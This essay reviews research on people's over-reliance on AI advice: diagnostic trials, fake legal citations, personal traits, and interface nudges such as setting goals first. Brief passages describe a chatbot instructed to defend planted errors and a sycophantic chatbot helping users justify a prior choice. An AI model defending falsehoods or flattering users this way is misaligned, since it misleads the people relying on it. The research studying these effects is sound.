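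A randomised trial gives better evidence that doctors leave some of their knowledge unused. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases. All could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each case, based on ratings by three other kinds of language model. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group's, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points. These signals contained no medical facts, so the doctors must have improved their scores by using what they already knew or could look up.

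Doctors can also improve on bad advice instead of just accepting or rejecting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care doctors difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors decided how much fluid and how much of the drugs that raise blood pressure to give. Some saw a treatment recommended by an AI that uses patient records to estimate the risk of death (it isn't a language model). Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

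Doctors who saw the AI's recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed it, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Doctors without AI chose one 47.1% of the time, and the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

When the AI's recommendation was poor, doctors who saw it chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different dose, in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% among doctors without AI. When the recommendation was good, they chose a treatment one step away in 21.3% of decisions, compared with 48.7% among doctors without AI. The adjustments to poor advice were far more likely to be optimal than treatments further away. The doctors still showed some over-reliance, because seeing a recommendation made them more likely to choose exactly that treatment, and this effect was not clearly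 weaker when the recommendation was poor.

### Invented citations and quotations

In 2023, a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is the best-known example in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, now keeps a public database of cases like it. The database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

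A lawyer needs little expertise to check whether a case exists, because court records are searchable. When a lawyer cites an invented case in a filing, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked it up.

In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at England's Crown Prosecution Service decided to continue prosecuting a boy over something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. Her written record of the decision cited a nonexistent case, *R v J*, three times. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the problem after they received the record in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The Guardian reported that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

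The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation for citing a fictitious case "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error hadn't affected the outcome. The Crown Prosecution Service had already put another fictitious case before the same court (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*).

Hicks reports that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee found the same in Britain. In his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents involved people without a lawyer, 18% involved lawyers, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Lee warns that his figures don't show that lawyers are more careful, although they may well be. Nobody knows how many documents each group wrote with AI.

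The same gap prevents anyone from turning the totals into an error rate. In Charlotin's own description of *AI Hallucination Cases*, the database covers decisions in which a court discussed the problem, not every fake citation. The number of recorded cases is therefore roughly:

recorded cases = documents written with AI × share filed with an invented citation × share that a court notices and discusses × share that the database finds

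The database includes only the invented citations that courts caught, so the share they missed is unknown. If it recorded 400 cases in three months, courts may have received 400 documents with invented citations and caught them all, or received 4,000 and caught a tenth. It also leaves out the invented citations that lawyers removed before filing, which would be the most useful evidence of how well lawyers catch errors.

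Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He attributes the fall largely to better AI, but lawyers may also be checking more, or courts may be commenting less. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered", and he doesn't regard hallucinations as a major problem. He may be right, but his count can't establish that because it includes only errors that courts caught. Hicks points out that AI also produces arguments that subtly harm a client, and looking up citations won't reveal them.

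Writers who specialise in AI have made similar mistakes. Axios reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. The AI reporter Benj Edwards lost his job in 2026 for publishing invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent. Both cases came to light after publication, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate either. Invented quotations may escape notice more often than invented court cases, because there is no public record of everything a person has said.

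### When the expert is wrong

In the trials with planted errors, the researchers knew that the AI was wrong. At work, the only sign of an error may be that an expert disagrees with the AI, and sometimes the expert is mistaken.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in theoretical physics for 50 research problems with unpublished answers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. The researchers compared the specialists' answers with those of several AI systems, and at first thought that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right in each of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

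When a physicist and an AI disagree, the chance that the AI is wrong depends on how often each makes mistakes. Suppose the physicist gets 5% of such problems wrong and the AI gets 2% wrong. If their mistakes are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they will disagree on 6.9% of problems, and the AI will be wrong in only about 29% of those disagreements. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model in the same test, got 58% of the problems wrong. Under the same assumptions, an AI with that error rate would be wrong in about 97% of its disagreements with the physicist.

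An expert's disagreement with an AI is a good reason to check both answers, but it doesn't prove that the AI is wrong. Physicists can settle a dispute by redoing the calculation. They may still miss an error that they and the AI both made, because their agreement gives nobody a reason to look again.

Doctors often can't check an AI's recommendation by redoing a calculation. In the sepsis experiment, the researchers called a treatment "optimal" if a panel of five experts had rated it highly. If the AI recommended a better treatment than the panel's choice, they would still count a doctor who followed it as over-relying on the AI.

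Doctors also sometimes reject good AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct AI suggestions and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well on its own.

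### Which parts of expertise help

Knowledge of the particular question seems to help most. The dermatology doctors, who had their own answers to compare with the AI's, were much better at telling right advice from wrong than the people judging hotel reviews. The sepsis doctors knew enough to turn a poor recommendation into a better one.

Medical training doesn't seem to protect doctors from AI errors when their knowledge doesn't apply. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with an imaginary disease and drug. An AI had supposedly labelled each of 60 patients as highly or weakly sensitive to the drug. The 105 doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

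The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 100, at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50. They could have noticed that treated patients recovered equally often under either label. But by following the labels, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. The researchers had found the same pattern in an earlier study of ordinary internet users.

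The evidence on years of experience is mixed. Experience reduced the harm in the mammography experiment, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026), a review of 45 studies, found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI, though results were inconsistent across studies.

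Experience may partly just make professionals more reluctant to accept advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors adopted the AI's diagnosis in 65.8% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 84.0% for senior trainees. When they rejected the AI's diagnosis, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases and senior trainees in 14 of 30, so there is no sign that the professors were better at choosing which advice to reject. These numbers are small, and the two groups disagreed with the AI about different cases.

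It is harder to tell whether responsibility helps, because none of the doctors in these experiments could harm a real patient. Its effect may depend on whether anyone else is likely to notice a mistake. Axios describes a March 2026 paper which found that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A senior prosecutor reviewing a colleague's decision did not notice that *R v J* was imaginary, but the lawyers whose client stood to gain from an error did.

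## Personal traits that go with independent judgement

People can respond very differently to the same advice from the same AI. In one of Shaw and Nave's experiments with reasoning puzzles, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the assistant once or never, and the other 315 did so at least twice. If lasting traits explain such differences, it might be possible to predict who will over-rely on AI, or to teach people not to.

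Independent judgement means accepting or rejecting advice for reasons one has assessed, whether about the answer or its source. Someone who follows a diagnostic system because they have checked its record is judging independently, even if they never disagree with it. Rejecting an answer only because a machine wrote it does not count as independent judgement. Experiments rarely record people's reasons, so researchers usually infer independent judgement from which advice people accept.

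### Independence and contrariness

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A contrarian follows only 10% of its answers, regardless of whether they are right. An independent judge follows 90% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers followed, of 80 | Wrong answers overridden, of 20 | d′ | c | Final answers right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
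| Contrarian | 8 | 18 | 0 | 1.3 | 26 |
| Independent judge | 72 | 15 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 87 |

The contrarian has a very strict threshold for accepting advice (c) and no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′). But a researcher who counted only the wrong answers each person overrode would rank the contrarian first. Much of the research on traits has this weakness because it reports only how people handle wrong advice.

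Shaw and Nave call the people who hardly used their assistant "Independents". In the third experiment, Independents without payment or feedback solved 44.7% of the puzzles, compared with an average of 52% for frequent users. Independents avoided the assistant's errors but also went without its help. If the assistant had been right 90% of the time and people had used it the same way, frequent users would have solved about 72%.

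In the second experiment, independents scored about the same as frequent users on a short intelligence test, averaging 6.16 compared with 6.12. The main difference was that independents trusted AI less. Most of them had seen few or none of the assistant's answers, so their results show little about how well they would have judged those answers.

### Enjoying thought and being good at it

Shaw and Nave used questionnaires to measure need for cognition (enjoyment of effortful thinking) and general trust in AI. They also measured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with a two-minute test of 13 questions. They compared all three traits with what people did after consulting the assistant.

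The table shows how the odds change for someone one standard deviation above average on each trait. A figure of 2 means twice the odds of an average person, and 0.5 means half.

| Trait | Following a wrong answer, first experiment | Following any answer, second experiment | Adopting a wrong answer instead of solving the puzzle, all experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
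| Need for cognition | No clear link | No clear link | 0.46 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 | No clear link | 0.37 |

An odds ratio can make a difference look larger than it is. Someone who follows 80% of wrong answers has odds of 4 to 1 of following one. Multiplying those odds by 3.5 gives 14 to 1, which means following about 93% of wrong answers.

Dolan (2026) writes in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* that people with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking, rejected wrong answers more often. That is true of the combined data, but in the first two experiments the trait didn't reliably predict what people did after consulting the assistant. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking consulted the assistant less often and solved more of the puzzles on which it was wrong. They could have solved more of these puzzles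 just because they asked less often.

The combined figures compare people who adopted a wrong AI answer with people who overrode it and then solved the puzzle. Intelligent people are better at solving puzzles, so the figures partly reflect how well people would have done without AI. The figures also cover only wrong answers, so they can't show whether the same people were too quick to reject right ones.

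Jones and colleagues found a similar but smaller link in their first three experiments. For each additional standard deviation in need for cognition, the assistant persuaded people 3.9 percentage points less often. At that rate, it would persuade people two standard deviations above average about 16 points less often than people two standard deviations below. The assistant's record made a much larger difference when people got feedback.

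The researchers tested ten traits for a link with persuasion, and only need for cognition still showed one after they corrected for the number of tests. That link was clear only for changes in confidence, and fell just short of statistical significance for changes of answer. The researchers controlled for whether the assistant was arguing for a true or a false answer, but didn't test whether need for cognition helped more against false ones. People who enjoy thinking may therefore be harder to persuade of true answers as well as false ones.

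Jones and colleagues suggest that resisting a fluent, detailed argument takes effort, which some people are more willing to make than others. This is plausible, but the trait could also reflect something else, such as ability or education. Ability is unlikely to explain all of it, since Shaw and Nave found only weak correlations between their trait measures (none stronger than 0.19 in either direction). Differences in education can't explain much of the result from Jones and colleagues, because the participants in all three experiments were undergraduates at one university. For the same reason, the result may not hold for people in general.

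A preference for definite answers, called need for cognitive closure, may go with less independent judgement. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people high in this trait followed the assistant more often, though they weren't clearly less accurate. Nahar and colleagues had found that such people rated true and false answers more alike. Both effects are modest.

### Trust in AI and confidence in oneself

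General trust in AI was the strongest predictor in Shaw and Nave's experiments. People who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and were more likely to follow its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Trust therefore seems to make people readier to accept advice without making them better or worse at telling good advice from bad. This hurt them a lot here because the assistant was wrong half the time. With an assistant that was nearly always right, the most trusting people would probably have done best.

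Trust may also be partly a result of using the assistant. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, when some had just relied on AI for most of their answers. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) offers some support for this. Its second experiment randomly assigned 300 people to plan events with or without AI advice, and receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

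*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) proposes that trusting AI leads students to use it routinely, and that each use strengthens a habit of quickly handing problems over to it, until they feel less need to understand the work themselves. If this is right, a person's trust in AI partly reflects how they have used it before.

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a survey reported in the 2025 paper *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers, whose jobs mainly involve handling information. The workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more when they were more confident in their own ability.

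Lee and colleagues relied entirely on self-reports and didn't observe anyone at work or count the errors that people missed. Self-confident workers may think more critically, or they may only be more willing to describe themselves as critical thinkers. People may also be confident in AI mainly on easy tasks, such as tidying up the wording of an email, where less scrutiny is sensible. That would produce the same pattern in the survey.

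### Knowing the subject and knowing one's limits

General familiarity with a subject did little to protect people from being persuaded in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants who rated their own expertise in physics, logic and probability more highly got more questions right at the start, but the assistant persuaded them just as easily, and in probability slightly more easily. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result mostly compares beginners with people who had taken a course or two. People who were sure of a particular right answer did resist, as did many of the dermatology doctors who had worked out their own diagnosis first.

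It might also help to be able to tell a solid belief from a guess, since a person who can do this knows when to defer and when to argue. Colombatto and colleagues studied part of this metacognitive ability in their first experiment. They asked 200 American adults to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat, and to rate beforehand how confident they were in themselves and in the AI. Participants could then request a plan from GPT-4. The researchers had removed an important step from each of the AI's plans without telling the participants.

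Participants requested the AI's plan for 81% of the events. They asked less often when they were confident in their own planning, and copied less of the plan when they did ask. When they were confident in the AI, they asked more often and copied more. Self-confident people therefore looked more independent on most of these measures.

They were no better at noticing the missing step. People included it in 15% of the plans they wrote with the AI's help and 30% of those they wrote without it, and neither kind of confidence predicted who included it. Leaving it out is an omission error, like those in the flight simulator. Some of the difference may arise because people who doubted their planning asked for help more often. The step was also rare in both groups, which makes any link with confidence hard to detect.

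The AI still helped overall. Plans written with it covered about 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those written without it. The researchers had offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event, so people had a reason to keep the AI's long list and perhaps less reason to look for missing steps.

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that AI advice disrupts people's insight into their own performance. Among people who took the advice, the more self-confident ones wrote slightly less complete plans. The comparison with people who declined the advice is weaker than it sounds, because the link between confidence and completeness in that group could have been zero. Confident people may also have cut more from the AI's plan, which would have shortened their plans without affecting their insight.

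The experiment measured how confident people were but not how accurate their confidence usually is, so it can't show whether people with good self-knowledge catch more errors. Shaw told Dolan that he thinks users often fail to notice when AI is "quietly doing the thinking for you". If so, people also need to know how much of an answer is their own, and a general confidence questionnaire wouldn't measure that.

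### What over-reliant users do differently

What people do during a conversation may be more informative than a questionnaire. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people, mostly students, as they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to make errors and to defend them if anyone objected. There were three kinds of task:

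- Participants ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving on the Moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, with reasons such as that matches are crucial on the Moon because oxygen is limited.
- They summarised a 700-word science article, and the chatbot's summary contained 11 altered facts.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen, for which the chatbot supplied 20 errors, such as wrong admission prices.

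The researchers scored over-reliance by how many errors remained in the summary or itinerary, or by how much worse people's ranking was with the chatbot than without it. They then used a program to group similar stretches of activity, each 10 to 60 seconds long, and looked for groups in which over-reliance was unusually high or low.

In the trip task, people who over-relied on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing the text. Those who over-relied less pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result. In the ranking task, over-reliant people went back to the chatbot for each item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds. The others read its answer, returned to the task and placed several items on their own.

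Some careful users began the summary and travel tasks by scrolling slowly through the instructions or article, a pattern that never appeared in the groups with high over-reliance. One participant recalled having "a rough outline in my mind" before using the chatbot.

Nine people in the ranking task paused for a long time, then typed and retyped a follow-up question to the chatbot. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" These people had noticed that something might be wrong, yet their over-reliance was high. Another participant described discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Liu and colleagues interpret this as metacognitive monitoring without control, meaning that people sensed a problem but didn't act on it effectively. They asked for more evidence from the chatbot they doubted, which had instructions to defend its error.

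Some of these signs are less informative than they look. Pasting a paragraph that contains three errors puts all three in the itinerary unless the participant removes them, so copying is almost part of what the researchers measured. Participants also had only 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, so they may have copied quickly to finish on time. Most of the patterns appeared in only one of the three tasks. The researchers interpreted each pattern afterwards, with help from participants' own descriptions, and say they have too little data to predict who will over-rely.

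It is also unclear whether these behaviours reflect stable personal traits. The same person may paste a travel plan without reading it but check a rental contract line by line. Liu and colleagues point out that motivation, time pressure and unfamiliarity with the subject can all produce the same clicks.

### Whether such habits can be taught

Even if people with a higher need for cognition make fewer errors, teaching people to enjoy thinking might not help them catch more. Testing whether training helps requires an experiment that trains some people and not others. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI, Bocconi University and other institutions, ran such an experiment with 1,053 first-year students of economics, management and finance. The training was in causal reasoning, which is a skill rather than a personality trait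 but could support independent judgement.

The training was a short game with three lessons. Students learned to lay out a chain of causes and effects, explain why each cause would have its effect, and state conditions under which their claim would be false. The third lesson could also help people check an AI's answer.

The researchers assigned each class to receive the training, access to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), both or neither. Students without the training played a similar game with no instruction in reasoning. Everyone then had 45 minutes to write up to 180 words of advice on how their university's merchandise shop could reach more former students.

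Trained students explained mechanisms more often than students who had neither training nor ChatGPT (by about 0.55 standard deviations), and stated what would prove them wrong much more often (by about 0.85). Their ideas were also more varied, and these benefits didn't disappear when students also had ChatGPT. ChatGPT alone made arguments more coherent and increased the number of ideas, but didn't lead students to explain mechanisms or test their claims.

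In these comparisons, Asirvatham and colleagues scored the students' reasoning, the number and variety of their ideas, and the quality of their advice, but didn't measure error detection. A recommendation for a gift shop has no single correct answer, and the researchers hadn't planted falsehoods for students to find. A student could have learned to state what would disprove their own proposal and still have accepted an invented sales figure from ChatGPT.

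The researchers explicitly asked the trained students to use what they had learned, and the task came straight after the game. The trial therefore shows that students can apply a new method when someone has just asked them to. It does not establish the researchers' broader conclusion that people who learn a cognitive skill will go on using it when a capable AI is available. With only 13 classes across four conditions, differences between classes could also have affected the results.

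Students had little to gain from the training in this task. Master's students rated the recommendations on a five-point scale without knowing any correct answer. Access to ChatGPT raised the average rating by 0.86 points, from an estimated 2.09, while the training alone had no effect or a slightly negative one. Raters tended to give lower scores to recommendations that explained mechanisms or stated what would prove them wrong, so a student who noticed this would have a reason to stop doing both.

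## Setting goals before accepting a plan

When Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded people using a chatbot, one participant remembered having an outline in mind before asking for help. Deciding what one wants before asking is a habit, so it may be easier to teach than a love of thinking.

A goal is what would count as success, such as paying off a credit card by December. A plan is a set of steps for reaching it, such as cancelling two subscriptions and putting the savings towards the card. Chatbots readily write plans for people who have said almost nothing about their goals.

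Setting a goal is different from writing a detailed prompt. "Write 600 words in five sections, with a friendly tone and a table" is detailed, but it leaves out the text's purpose. A user can also write a precise goal on a notepad and send the chatbot a single line. Including the goal in the prompt will usually produce a better plan. But the chatbot may then repeat the goal's wording when it describes the plan, even if the steps won't achieve the goal, so the user still has to compare the two.

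The order of goal, plan and check comes from research on self-regulated learning, or how students manage their own studying. In 2000 the psychologist Barry Zimmerman described a cycle in which learners set goals and plan, monitor their work as they do it, and then judge the result. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans in AI-Assisted Writing*, summarise two related accounts. Philip Winne and Allyson Hadwin's model includes the products of a learner's work and the standards for evaluating them. Diane Halpern's account of critical thinking has a cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluating. A student working alone has to find those standards, but a chatbot can supply them to its user along with the plan and the work itself.

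### A standard the AI did not supply

The argument for setting a goal first has three steps:

1. Whether a plan is worth following depends on the goal.
2. If people take their goal from the plan, the plan will suit it, however poor the plan is.
3. A goal they set before seeing the plan is a standard that the AI didn't supply, so the plan can fail to meet it.

Suppose Maya's parents-in-law are coming from Argentina in six months. She writes down that she wants to talk with them in Spanish through a whole dinner. She then asks a chatbot how to learn Spanish, and it suggests 20 new words a day, a grammar unit every week and a news article every Sunday. It says she will know about 3,600 words by the time her parents-in-law arrive.

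The plan would have Maya spend six months without speaking Spanish or hearing anyone speak it. This gap is obvious when she compares the plan with the goal she wrote down, but the plan looks excellent if she starts to think of her goal as learning 3,600 words. She can notice the gap without knowing any Spanish, and ask for conversation practice instead of the news articles.

The argument is a little too strong. People can spot some faults without a goal of their own, such as a timetable with two classes at the same hour. A plan can also fail to meet its own goal, for example if Maya can't remember 20 new words a day. But if she takes her goal from the plan, she loses the chance to notice that it leads somewhere she didn't want to go. Her own goal also has to be specific enough to rule out some plans, since nearly any plan would satisfy "get better at Spanish".

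In his 2025 essay *Galaxy brain resistance*, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks how hard it is to abuse a style of thinking to justify something one has already decided for other reasons. He compares this with falsifiability in science, the requirement that a theory rule something out: "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing." One of his defences is to hold firm principles that override clever reasoning. A written goal works similarly on a smaller scale, because it can give people a reason to reject a plan even when the explanation for it is persuasive.

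Buterin mainly worries about people who choose a conclusion and then look for arguments to support it. Chatbot users can do this too. Someone who has decided to quit their job and asks how to do it has chosen a plan before setting a goal, and a sycophantic chatbot will probably help them justify that choice.

Asking the AI to improve its own plan doesn't give the user an outside standard for judging it either. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, found signs that people trusted a plan more after the model that wrote it had refined it, but they didn't become more accurate at evaluating plans.

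### When a plan should change the goal

One objection is that good options can rightly change what people want. Someone new to a subject may not know which goals are realistic until they see some plans.

Suppose the chatbot points out that at a family dinner, with several people talking at once, Maya will spend most of her time listening. She may then decide that following the conversation matters more than speaking well. This is a good reason to change her goal, because she wanted to talk with her parents-in-law to get to know them.

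Switching to "learn 3,600 words" would be different, because her only reason would be that the plan offers it. A fair test is whether her reason for the new goal would still hold if she had never seen the plan. The point about listening passes this test. Writing down the first goal helps even if she later abandons it, because she can see that she has changed her mind and ask herself why.

### What a clear goal can't reveal

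A more serious objection is that setting a goal doesn't expose false claims. Suppose the improved plan has Maya practise *vosotros*, a plural "you", because the chatbot says Argentinian families use it among themselves. In fact they say *ustedes*, and *vosotros* is used mainly in Spain. The lesson seems to suit her goal, and the false claim doesn't contradict anything she knows.

Her goal can still help her choose what to check, though she needs another source to find out what is true. How her parents-in-law address people will matter at dinner, so it is worth asking her husband about it, whereas a wrong date in a lesson on the history of Spanish would do little harm.

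Experienced users run into the same limit. *How people check Claude's work* (September 2026) reports on interviews that Anthropic conducted, using an AI interviewer, with 129 people who had signed up for its courses on using AI. Sixty-two of them named something that made checking difficult, most often not knowing the subject well enough. The researchers had expected the most common difficulty to be lack of time. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to evaluate Claude's recommendations. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, and most had used AI for at least six months, so people in general may face different obstacles.

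Anthropic suggests that people write a reusable list of questions for the kind of work they produce most often, covering what a great version does and how such work usually goes wrong. One question can be whether the writer has traced every figure to a source, but the writer will catch a false figure this way only by doing the tracing.

### Prompting people to state their goals

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested whether an interface can get people to think about goals first. They had 297 American adults each write two workplace documents with GPT-5.3, a proposal on whether a city should give its employees a four-day week and advice to a client on hybrid working.

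For the first document, about half the participants had two extra panels. After they typed a request, one panel had questions about their message, their reader, the effect they wanted, their main objective and how much depth they needed. The other helped them break the task down with suggested ways to analyse the problem, a structure and points to consider. The AI wrote a draft only after that. The remaining participants used an ordinary chat, as everyone did for the second document.

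The main measure was a score from GPT-5.4, which rated all 594 texts from 1 to 4 on seven criteria. The panels raised the average score by about 0.09 points on the first document. People who had used them also scored about 0.07 points higher on the second, which they wrote without the panels. These effects are small relative to the variation in scores (Hedges' g of 0.29 and 0.21). A randomly chosen text by a panel user would score higher than one from the other group about 58% of the time for the first document and 56% for the second.

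People who rated a sample of 107 texts found a larger advantage, about 0.44 points on the first document and 0.43 on the second. They saw the biggest gains in feasibility, such as realistic steps and timelines. But the raters read the texts with their original formatting, and the extra headings in panel users' texts may have influenced the ratings. The researchers had removed the formatting before GPT-5.4 scored the texts.

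| | First document, with panels | First document, no panels | Second document, panels earlier | Second document, never had panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 27.8 | 16.4 | 10.8 | 10.6 |
| Mental load (1 to 10) | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Recalled the topic three days later | 65% | 46% | 54% | 38% |

The extra time doesn't seem to explain the better writing, since adjusting for it left the results almost unchanged. The memory result is less certain because only 159 people answered the follow-up survey.

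In their prompts for the second document, participants who had used the panels scored 8.5 out of 21 for how clearly they stated a goal, compared with 6.4 for the others. But 119 of the 297 participants, including 37% of those who had used the panels, pasted in much of the researchers' wording. The researchers scored these prompts as zero, even when they were detailed, because the participants hadn't worked out a goal for themselves.

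People liked the AI less when the interface made them think. On five-point scales, people who used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful and felt 0.25 points less in control. Some complained about having to specify everything at the start, and one found it hard to choose between goals such as "being persuasive or using emotional appeal". If the panels were optional, many people would probably skip them.

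Kewenig and colleagues didn't preregister the study, meaning they didn't publicly commit to their analyses beforehand. They also only tested the two panels together, so the benefit may have come mostly from breaking down the task.

The experiment also only partly tests the argument for setting goals first, because the AI generated the options in both panels. Participants considered their goals before they saw a draft, but they did so with the AI's suggestions in front of them. People may often form goals this way in ordinary use. Kewenig and colleagues cite *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026), in which Kim, Mindel and colleagues credited the AI with 11% to 26% of the contributions that shaped the goal in real conversations. Users tended to overestimate their own share.

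Starting work without the AI would be closer to what the argument recommends. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhi, Kumar and Lee in which people who began without a language model did better at critical thinking when they had enough time.

Nobody in the study by Kewenig and colleagues had to find an error. The closest measure to error detection was a score for evidence and credibility. GPT-5.4 scored panel users' first documents about 0.12 points higher on it, but human raters saw no advantage. Under the scoring guide, support had to be specific, relevant and credible. An invented statistic can appear to meet that standard, so a higher score doesn't show that the facts were right.

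### Asking what a plan takes for granted

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often show users a plan before they start. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) found that people who took part in the planning could repair some imperfect plans, but stepping in during execution helped more consistently. Taking part in planning and execution was much more mentally demanding. Participants couldn't revise the plan once the agent had begun, so any faults they had missed stayed in it.

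Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a well-chosen question helps people catch such faults. The question was a cognitive forcing function, a step in an interface that makes users think before they can accept AI output. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing customer reviews of an app. For each task they saw the source material, a plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans had a planted fault (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), which was also in the draft.

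One group had to choose a step and identify what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers counted accepting faulty work as over-reliance.

Over-reliance was lowest in the group that looked for assumptions and highest in the group that asked "what if". This was the only statistically significant difference in over-reliance, and it was small (Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). The result is fair evidence that looking for assumptions works better than asking "what if", but not that it works better than doing both or neither.

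In an appendix analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was instead the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for the group with no question and 58% for the "what if" group. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe these results as consistent with the main ones. People also did better on tasks with faults in this analysis, but worse on them in the main results. Accidentally counting mistakes as correct answers would explain both reversals. If that happened, the correct figures would be 67%, 48% and 42%, in line with the main results, but the paper doesn't show whether it did.

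Interviews with 12 other people suggest how the assumptions question might help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The question prompted them to go back to a step in the plan, and they noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source material. Another realised that a plan favoured one group's point of view, which the task hadn't asked for.

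Both of them found a problem by comparing the plan with something outside it. Asking "what if this step failed?" doesn't require that comparison, because people can answer it without considering whether the step belongs in the plan. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it does show that having a goal beforehand isn't enough, since everyone could read the task description before seeing the plan and people still missed faults.

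Participants' opinions were a poor guide to what worked. They rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, but answering both didn't significantly reduce over-reliance.

### Goals and fact-checking in ordinary conversations

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people behave when no experimenter is prompting them. It used Claude to check 9,830 conversations with several exchanges, all from one week in January 2026, for each of 11 user behaviours. In 1,209 of these conversations, Claude produced something such as a document, a program or an interactive tool.

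In those 1,209 conversations, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5 points) and give examples (13.4 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points).

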